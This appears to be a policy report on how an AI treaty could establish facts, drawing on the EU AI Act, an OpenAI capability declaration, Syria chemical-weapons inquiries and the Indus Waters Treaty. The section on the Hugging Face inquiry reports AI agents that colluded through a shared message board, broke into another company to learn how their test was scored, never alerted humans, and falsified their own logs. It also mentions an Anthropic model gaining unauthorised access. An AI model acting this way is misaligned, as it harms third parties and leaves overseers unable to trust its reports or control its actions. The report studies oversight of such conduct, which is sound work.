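The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has far more support but less detail about procedure. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The signatories urge governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could verify compliance independently.

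The organisers deliberately endorse no red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples still need much work. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown security flaws systematically faster than defenders can repair them. An unchanged model could cross that line if defenders became slower. Testers could measure how quickly the model finds flaws, but they would also need to measure how quickly an entire industry repairs them. Parties would also dispute whether the developer's precautions were enough to make a release "controlled".

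### A developer's declaration about its own model

OpenAI already applies a capability threshold to its own models. Under its internal safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

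On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on that test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a well-protected operating system.

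This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and it comes from much harder targets than AISI's undefended network. But it does not fully establish that Astra meets OpenAI's definition. The definition requires "many" systems without saying how many, and the announcement describes a few. The announcement also does not specify how much the experts guided the work, which matters because the definition concerns attacks without human help. Two impartial panels could disagree about whether Astra had reached the threshold even if they accepted every reported result.

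OpenAI makes the decision itself, so it did not need a panel to agree. An advisory group of its own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and then OpenAI's leadership decides. The company can also change the rules. In an April 2025 update, it said it might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

The consequences were also milder than under either treaty proposal. OpenAI must apply safeguards to a Critical model during development as well as before release, but it may continue to build and sell the model. The company delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks, partly in response to a July incident with other models, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers. It released Astra to the public days after the declaration.

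The declaration took up OpenAI's time and brought restrictions, so it is more believable than a claim that a model is harmless. But a developer can also gain from announcing that its model is dangerously capable. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the cyber abilities of its Mythos models, and Epoch AI then examined the public evidence. If reaching a threshold led to a ban, developers would have much less reason to declare it, so a treaty could not rely on such declarations.

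One part of OpenAI's procedure would be worth copying. On 7 August, more than three weeks before the declaration, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That doubt was enough for it to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A treaty could likewise impose lighter duties, such as tighter security and further tests, when a capability cannot be ruled out, and require a halt only after a finding of "reached".

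The mandate would then have to define how much evidence is enough to resolve doubt about a model, or a rival could keep a lawful model under restrictions indefinitely. For the network attack, it might accept that a model lacks the capability if it fails all sixty of sixty attempts, after the testers have used the developer's own software and given the model a limited amount of further training.

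## Fact-finding in use today: the EU AI Act and the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI judged its own model, which would not satisfy a rival government. The European Union already has an outside authority for such questions. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of large models in all 27 member states. The developers' duties depend on both the compute used in training and what the model can do. That same week, three researchers were working in OpenAI's offices to establish how its agents had broken into another company. OpenAI had invited them, whereas the Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses. The researchers published their findings before the end of the month, but the Commission does not appear to have published any by early December.

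### Compute raises the question, capabilities decide it

Under the Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission presumes under Article 51 that it has such capabilities until its developer shows otherwise.

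According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. This is feasible because it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission of the total and the method used to estimate it. Otherwise, it must track its compute use and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold.

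Under Article 52, the developer can at the same time argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. It can submit test results, forecasts and details of the model's design, but it bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards such as filters do not help its case, because they do not change what the model is capable of. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

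Placing the burden of proof on the developer addresses one weakness of capability tests, because a low score is unlikely to be enough on its own when the model may be scoring below its true ability. The standard would not suit a treaty, however. The Commission expects the required level to change as the best models improve, so a model could qualify in March and fall short in December without having changed. This does little harm when qualifying leads to testing duties, but a ban worded the same way would make no sense, because some model is always the most advanced, however weak it is.

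The Commission can also place a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

### What the Commission counts

The guidelines also answer most of the counting questions over which A and B might quarrel.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| All training that changed the model's parameters, including later rounds | Yes |
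| Training of other models merged into this one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training text that is not public, including discarded drafts | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training text that is public | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one learned | No |
| Training helper models that score the model's attempts | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |
| Tests, and experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

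Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a 50-billion-parameter model wrote all of that text, generating it adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. If the company put the text on the internet, that added compute would no longer count and the total would drop below the threshold, although the model would be the same. The Commission leaves out public synthetic text because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. That is fair to a developer who collects such text unknowingly, but as worded the exception also covers a company that publishes its own. Few companies would do so just to avoid the threshold, since competitors could use the text too.

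The Commission accepts a compute estimate if, in the developer's best judgment, the true figure is within 30% of it. A company could therefore estimate a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 9.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, and not notify anyone. This tolerance is reasonable for a threshold that triggers testing duties, but under a treaty limit it would leave every run near the limit in dispute.

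The estimate also comes from the developer, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that disliked the counting rule could challenge it there.

### Who raises the alarm and who decides

The scientific panel is the closest thing in the Act to a fact-finding body with a narrow mandate. The Commission recruited 60 independent experts for it under Article 68. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under Article 90, the alert must describe the facts and give reasons. It also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members. The panel reports only a suspicion, which the Commission may choose to investigate.

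The Commission's own powers go much further. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information. If the replies are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the board of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for access to the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs, so that the company cannot see how the testers use the model. A fact-finding body with these rights could avoid many of the disputes over tools and settings that complicate capability tests.

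If the Commission thinks a developer has broken the rules, it sends preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to reply. Under Article 101, it can then fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to change or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

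The Commission therefore gathers the facts, decides whether a company has breached its duties and sets the penalty. Companies accept this because they want to sell in Europe and can appeal to a court. Washington or Beijing would be very unlikely to grant a foreign institution the same powers. But the member states have accepted the Commission as the only enforcer of these duties, and A and B might consider a similar arrangement. As a result, the French government does not police the French developer Mistral, and Germany does not have to take France's word that Mistral complied.

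### The first requests and a dispute about prototypes

The Commission used its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests that day, according to Zhang Ying's commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

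Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October Euronews linked the security requests to two incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had already seen documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and considered them insufficient.

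A request for information does not establish a breach. According to the news site Arab48, the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced an evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Zhang argues that this exclusion may exempt the models that escaped control. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

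The Commission may have a way around this. According to its guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large initial training run belongs to the same model. If the prototype came from the same run as a product that OpenAI sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the prototype was a version of a model already on the market. No court has tested that argument. But whether the prototype and a product share a training run is a yes-or-no question of fact, and a body with a narrow mandate could settle it quickly from OpenAI's records.

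### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July, a little over two weeks after the attack, it announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to assess the agents' behaviour. METR had publicly proposed such inquiries the day before. It wanted independent researchers to look for root causes, which could take weeks or months, but thought that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The inquiry OpenAI agreed to was of the narrower kind.

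METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions in the mandate. The investigators were to find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It also set the period to examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The mandate excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help.

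Two METR employees and one from Redwood carried out the inquiry. They planned to spend two days on site and began with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts they pointed out what this selection might miss. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and eventually supplied about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. To check whether the new records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the records for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

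They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal prototype, and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. That 5% may matter to EU regulators, because the exemption for prototypes would not protect a model already on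 the market.

The agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, which the investigators were using as evidence. The investigators estimated that more than 7% of the records contained falsified entries. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out tampering that left no trace. A treaty body that relies on logs would have to ask whether the AI, as well as the company, had altered them.

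The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. These agents ran on Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed errors in their work and a tendency to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. It saw no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any. Investigators could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, but their mandate would have to allow it, and the host may resist giving a competitor's software access to its secrets.

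OpenAI published a report on 26 August, the same day as METR. OpenAI's report drew on METR's findings, but METR did not see it beforehand and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore had independent findings about what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of whether its safeguards should have stopped them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged there were warning signs weeks before the attack.

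### Invited and compulsory access compared

| | AI Act | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Commission | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| Who sets the question | The Commission, within the Act | Both, with OpenAI choosing the dates |
| Access to the model | Up to everything employees can reach | None to the main model |
| If the company refuses | Fines | No inquiry |
| Control over publication | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
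| Speed | No evaluation announced three months after the first requests | Four weeks from agreement to report |

The comparison of speed slightly favours the invited inquiry, because the Commission was using its powers for the first time and has to respect rights of defence. METR could not punish anyone, so it did not have to consider those rights. Four weeks is still quick, and much of that speed came from preparation. Although the inquiry was ad hoc, METR already had staff who knew how to read such records, and six of the seven questions closely resembled ones in its proposal. A treaty could get the same benefit from a small permanent staff and a set of standard questions, even if it appointed a new panel for each dispute.

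METR's report did not oblige anyone to act. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If Mätzler's date is right, the EU sent its first requests two days before METR published its report. Only the Senate inquiry clearly began after the report, and there is no public evidence that the report prompted it.

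The report is more likely to help those inquiries than to have started them. Senators and regulators can rely on METR for the number of agents, the models involved and the order of events, and concentrate on what OpenAI's managers knew. To find that out, they can demand documents using legal powers that METR lacked.

### An investigator who depends on the host

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of METR's report criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing severe restrictions on it. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of America's National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates a plane crash, and wanted legislation to compel companies to grant this after serious incidents if they would not do so voluntarily.

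The report partly supports this objection. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had contained more than a hundred. OpenAI also removed details of how the prototype was trained and used, which might have shown whether the AI Act applied. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also admits that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

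METR replies that it stands by its conclusions. It had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, and it states that the report mentions anything else OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore judge how far to trust the report, although they still can't see what is missing. The report's content is a better defence, because it described hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company, which OpenAI had strong reason to play down. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI's own report contained almost none of the agents' reasoning.

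The EU's rules on independence are stricter. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. METR had tested Sol in June, on terms that gave OpenAI a say over publication, so the Commission would have to weigh that relationship. It could still appoint METR, and its guidelines acknowledge that the field of outside evaluators is still developing. A treaty body would probably do better to employ such people for several years, bar them from working for developers during that time, and pay them enough to accept those terms.

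Another response is to have investigators in place before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded within AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

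The events of July suggest what such people could add. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a failure in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, new agents were communicating again. METR arrived three weeks later, but an evaluator already in the building could have questioned the restart and asked for the records before anyone had selected them.

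An embedded evaluator still depends on the host for an office, a login and probably a contract. Long familiarity with the staff could also make the evaluator more forgiving. The US nuclear regulator accepts that risk when it stations inspectors at power plants, but they are government employees who report to it. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI would answer the objection better if evaluators could report a serious incident to a public authority without the company's approval, and if the company could not dismiss them for doing so. For A and B, both governments would have to trust that authority.

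## Chemical weapons in Syria: separating what happened from who did it

METR's mandate did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. Syria is a longer-running example of a limited mandate. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent inspectors to establish whether anyone in the civil war there was using toxic chemicals as weapons, but they had no authority to say who. The government and its opponents blamed each other, so the mandate left out the question that mattered most to both. Two later bodies were allowed to identify those responsible, but for the best-known attack, at Douma in April 2018, this took almost five years.

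### A mission the suspect could accept

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack outside Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. By the following spring, reports of chlorine attacks were accumulating. Chlorine is hard for inspectors to investigate because it has many civilian uses and disperses quickly.

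The International Peace Institute (2017) points out that challenge inspections under the convention can examine whether a member state has used a chemical weapon. No state is known to have requested one. The OPCW's Director-General instead relied on his general authority to uphold the convention when he announced a Fact-Finding Mission on 29 April 2014. Syria accepted the mission in an exchange of letters and agreed to its terms of reference.

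The alleged attacks were in areas the government did not control. On 27 May the inspectors set out for the town of Kafr Zeyta during a ceasefire that both sides had confirmed in writing. A bomb struck the lead vehicle, and gunmen then fired on the convoy and detained some of the team for a time. The OPCW's first report (2014) does not identify the attackers. It concluded only that the available information lent credence to the view that someone had systematically used chlorine or a similar irritant. By February 2015 the mission had "a high degree of confidence" that this had happened in three villages, according to a decision of the OPCW's Executive Council.

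Syria had its own reasons to cooperate. A mission that could not name culprits posed little direct threat to the government and might still embarrass its enemies. Syrian officials told the inspectors that rebels were smuggling chemicals. They also said there were barrels of chlorine in a house in Kafr Zeyta, and asked the inspectors to check it.

The mission did not accept every allegation. According to a tally on the OPCW's website from about April 2024, it had examined 74 alleged uses and found that 20 had happened or probably had. Of these, 14 involved chlorine, three sarin and three mustard agent. In one case that the Syrian government had reported, the mission found no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone had used chemicals as a weapon.

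### A power granted, vetoed and voted back

In August 2015 the UN Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto, adopted Resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. Its job was to identify the people, groups or governments involved in chemical attacks, "to the greatest extent feasible". The mechanism could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that an attack took place. Over the next two years the mechanism blamed Syrian forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others.

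The arrangement broke down over Khan Shaykhun, a town where sarin killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October, two days before the mechanism reported that Syria was responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town or taken samples at the airbase from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. These were reasonable criticisms of the evidence. Russia vetoed two more draft extensions in November, and the mechanism closed. When a chemical attack was reported in Douma five months later, no international body had a mandate to identify who was responsible.

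Other governments then took the question to a forum without vetoes. On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work a year later.

| Body | Source of its authority | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | The Director-General, with Syria's consent | Whether someone used toxic chemicals as weapons |
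| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | The UN Security Council | Who did it, where the mission had found use |
| Investigation and Identification Team, from 2019 | A vote of the OPCW's members | Who did it, in cases the mechanism had not settled |

The vote did not change the mission's own mandate. Its final report on Douma came out eight months later and still assigned no blame, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted.

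### Two cylinders in Douma

In April 2018, Douma, about ten kilometres from Damascus, was a rebel stronghold that government forces had besieged for five years. On 7 April, during an offensive to retake it, dozens of people died in an apartment building. Three days later the OPCW told Syria it intended to send inspectors. The same day, Syria asked it to send them urgently and Russia promised to help. Without waiting for a finding, the United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed several of its sites on 14 April, the day the inspectors entered the country.

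The inspectors needed another week to reach Douma. Under the agreement to evacuate the town, Syria's army could not go in, so Russian military police controlled security at the sites. UN security staff went ahead to check two of them. A large crowd turned them back from one, and at the other they came under fire and someone set off an explosive, according to the OPCW (2018). The inspectors made their first visit on 21 April. By then the dead had been buried. The OPCW considered exhuming them, but Syria set conditions and the plan lapsed as time passed. Without examining a body, the inspectors could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical.

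The inspectors found more evidence in the buildings. A yellow gas cylinder about 1.4 metres long lay over a hole in the roof terrace of the building where people had died. A second lay on a bed in another building, under a hole in the ceiling. The inspectors also interviewed 39 people and had two laboratories analyse 44 samples. The laboratories found chlorinated compounds that do not occur naturally, but no nerve agents. Three independent engineering studies found the damage consistent with the cylinders having made the holes.

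The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It also found it "possible" that the gas had come from the two cylinders.

### Objections the mission could not answer

Syria's government rejected the report, according to Middle East Eye's *Syria rejects watchdog report on deadly chlorine attack on Douma*. Russia did not dispute that there might have been chlorine on the cylinders, but argued that someone had placed them by hand to incriminate the Syrian army. The OPCW (2019) published both governments' comments with its replies.

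| Objection | OPCW's answer |
|---|---|
| Some samples came from witnesses, with no proof of their origin | The mission tracked each sample from the moment it received it and took earlier gaps into account |
| Traces of TNT near the bed show that an explosion made the hole | After weeks of fighting, TNT was present in 20 samples |
| Rebels had a similar cylinder in a warehouse | It differed from the other two, and sampling it was unsafe |
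| One cylinder on a ventilated top floor could not have killed people on the floors below | The mission did not try to relate the deaths to the quantity of gas |
| A cylinder dropped from a helicopter's usual height would have done far more damage | The mission made no assumption about height or aircraft |

The answers about samples and TNT are reasonable, but those about the deaths and the helicopter don't resolve the objections. Russia had calculated that a cylinder dropped from 2,000 metres would hit the roof at about 200 metres a second, which is roughly its speed in a vacuum. An obvious reply is that air resistance would have slowed it. But the mission could not discuss how the cylinder might have fallen from a helicopter, because the OPCW considered it outside the mission's mandate to determine whether an aircraft dropped the cylinder or someone placed it by hand.

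Readers still drew their own conclusions about who was responsible. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* noted that independent analysts considered several details in the report consistent with the use of aircraft, which no rebel group in Syria had. The mission's finding that a falling object could explain the hole was therefore substantial evidence about who was responsible, so Russia focused its criticism on the engineering rather than the chlorine.

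The same boundary worsened a dispute within the OPCW. In May 2019 a leaked assessment by one of its engineers, Ian Henderson, concluded that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. A second former inspector alleged that managers had altered a draft of the mission's interim report to make the evidence look stronger. Critics of the OPCW saw a cover-up. One paper, *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission*, claimed that the organisation was hiding a staged attack in which the perpetrators had used civilians' bodies.

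The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson had not been a member of the mission. He also said that the assessment pointed to possible attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he had therefore passed it to the new identification team. A 2020 OPCW inquiry found that both men had breached confidentiality. Arias added that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis.

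These are fair reasons to give the two men's views less weight. The argument from the mandate is less convincing. Whether a cylinder fell or somebody carried it upstairs is a single question, and the mission had published three studies that supported one answer. Leaving out a fourth study that supported the other answer looked selective, even if its calculations were wrong. The OPCW would have done better to publish Henderson's assessment with a technical reply.

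### Naming the helicopter

The Investigation and Identification Team worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. Syria did not let it visit the sites. In 2018 the government had said it was keeping the two cylinders in a secure place for its own investigation, but in July 2021 it reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them. Russia refused to provide information because it considered the 2018 vote *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal powers of those who voted.

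The team still had the samples the Fact-Finding Mission had taken from the cylinders and their surroundings. It also collected 66 witness statements and consulted ten outside experts. To test the theory of a staged attack, specialists simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and dropped real cylinders in trials. Others modelled how the gas would have spread through the building. This work addressed the two objections the mission had not resolved.

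The OPCW (2023) published the result in January 2023. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The cylinder on the terrace had released its chlorine rapidly into the building and killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for such inquiries but is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

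The team described even its conclusion about which force dropped the cylinders as a finding of fact. In its view, whether the act was unlawful is a legal question for the OPCW's member states and the courts. On that reasoning, the 2014 limit on the mission excluded a factual question for political reasons, rather than separating facts from law.

### What the limit bought and what it cost

The clearest benefit of the narrow mandate was access. At Douma, Syria invited the mission and Russian military police guarded it, but neither government would help the later team that could name a culprit. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2021 Syria had seen the mission's finding and knew how much it had to lose. Also, if the OPCW had waited for a mission with the power to assign blame, the physical evidence might have disappeared before anyone collected it.

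The main drawback of the narrow mandate was delay. During those years Syria and Russia could reject accusations without answering an official finding. However, attribution brought little punishment when it came. After the team blamed Syrian forces for attacks in 2017 and 2018, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, a first for any state. Russia had meanwhile blocked attempts in the Security Council to refer the war to the International Criminal Court, as Rudaw pointed out. A broader mandate in 2014 would probably have shortened the argument about who was responsible, but it probably would not have stopped the attacks.

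Attribution would matter less in the dispute between A and B about a training run, because everyone knows whose data centre it is, than if an AI agent shut down a hospital and nobody admitted to operating it. In the hospital case, where attribution would matter a great deal, a first team could establish that an AI agent had caused the failure, and a second could trace its operator. The treaty should authorise both teams from the start, so that the second can begin work as soon as the first confirms that an agent was responsible, without a renewal that the suspect's ally could veto. Governments might accept this before they know who will be accused. The first team should also take its own copies of the logs. In Douma the inspectors left the cylinders with the government under suspicion, and the second team never saw them.

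### After the government fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites that his government had kept closed. The OPCW has had staff in Syria continuously since November 2025. In May 2026 it announced that its staff had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The OPCW's council restored Syria's vote in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs.

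Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, told the OPCW's annual conference in November that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages about the old chemical programme and helped investigators reach witnesses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic newspaper. He used to attend the conference for the White Helmets, the rescue group that Assad's government accused of helping to stage the Douma attack.

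The new government has an interest in proving its predecessor guilty, so the OPCW should check these papers as carefully as it checked Assad's denials. But inspectors can now compare them with sites and witness accounts inside Syria. The change also shows how much the earlier investigations depended on the host government. Defence24 reported in September that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration were still unresolved, twelve years after the OPCW began asking.

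## The Indus Waters Treaty: a neutral expert beside a court

Under the Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, an engineer appointed as a neutral expert can decide whether a dam's design breaks the treaty's rules, and his decision binds both countries. He has much more authority than the OPCW's first inspectors at Douma, who were not allowed to decide whether a cylinder had fallen from a helicopter. A neutral expert settled a dispute over one dam in 2007. Legal disputes go to a separate court of arbitration. Since 2016 the two governments have disagreed about which of the two bodies should hear the next case, and India now takes part in neither.

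### From commission to expert to court

The partition of India in 1947 left the upper reaches of the Indus rivers largely in India and the lower reaches in Pakistan. In April 1948 water stopped flowing through the canals from Indian to Pakistani Punjab for several weeks. The World Bank later brokered the Indus Waters Treaty, which gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if their design meets criteria that limit how much water a dam can hold back. Those limits matter to Pakistan because the river system feeds 80% of its irrigated agriculture, according to *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026).

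The treaty names three stages of a disagreement. It begins as a "question" for the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country. If the commissioners cannot agree, it becomes a "difference", and either commissioner can send it to a Neutral Expert if they think it is on a list in the treaty. The expert must be a highly qualified engineer. If the governments do not choose one within a month, the World Bank normally appoints one, so neither side can block the appointment. A difference that is not on the list becomes a "dispute". The governments then negotiate, and if that fails, either can demand a court of arbitration, whose members include lawyers and engineers.

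The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025) reproduces all 23 entries on the list. Some require little more than measurement, such as locating the boundary of a river basin. Another is whether one country has requested data that the treaty does not entitle it to. The expert may not deal with compensation unless both sides agree.

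Both referrals to an expert so far have relied on the eleventh entry, which covers whether a plant's design conforms to the treaty's criteria. The expert therefore has to decide whether the design breaches the treaty, as well as establish the facts. The criteria are also open to interpretation. One allows gates on a spillway only where conditions at the site make them necessary, and then only at the highest level consistent with "sound and economical design".

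If the commissioners disagree about whether a difference is on the list, the expert decides. If only part of it is, he can rule on that part or pass the whole difference on. But the treaty does not specify who classifies a disagreement when one government asks for an expert and the other asks for a court. Article IX(6) comes closest to settling this, since it suspends the steps towards a court while an expert is dealing with a difference, but it does not cover the period before the expert is appointed.

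### Baglihar, 2005–2007

Pakistan was the first to use the procedure. In January 2005 it asked the World Bank to appoint an expert to rule on Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab, one of the western rivers. The Bank chose Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss professor of engineering. He met the two governments five times, visited the site and a hydraulic model of the dam, and ruled on 12 February 2007. The Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) is India's account of his decision and the source of the figures below.

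| Feature | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Largest flood to design for | 14,900 cubic metres a second, against India's 16,500 | 16,500 |
| Gates on the spillway, which lets floodwater past the dam | Unnecessary, and too low | Necessary, and India's design complies |
| Freeboard, the height of the dam above the full water level | Too high | Reduce by 1.5 metres |
| Pondage, the water stored to cover daily and weekly changes in the plant's load | 6.22 million cubic metres, against India's 37.5 million | 32.56 million |
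| Intakes, where water enters the turbines | Could be about 7 metres higher | Raise by 3 metres |

The two pondage figures differ by a factor of six because the governments used different methods. Pakistan calculated how much storage the plant needed to produce constant power as the river rose and fell, while India calculated how much it needed to follow consumers' demand for electricity. Lafitte chose India's method but assumed a slightly different daily pattern of generation, which moved the result about a sixth of the way towards Pakistan's figure. His choice of method therefore affected the result far more than his assumption about the daily pattern, and that choice depended on what the treaty meant by pondage. A and B would face the same problem if their engineers had to decide whether later rounds of training count towards the limit.

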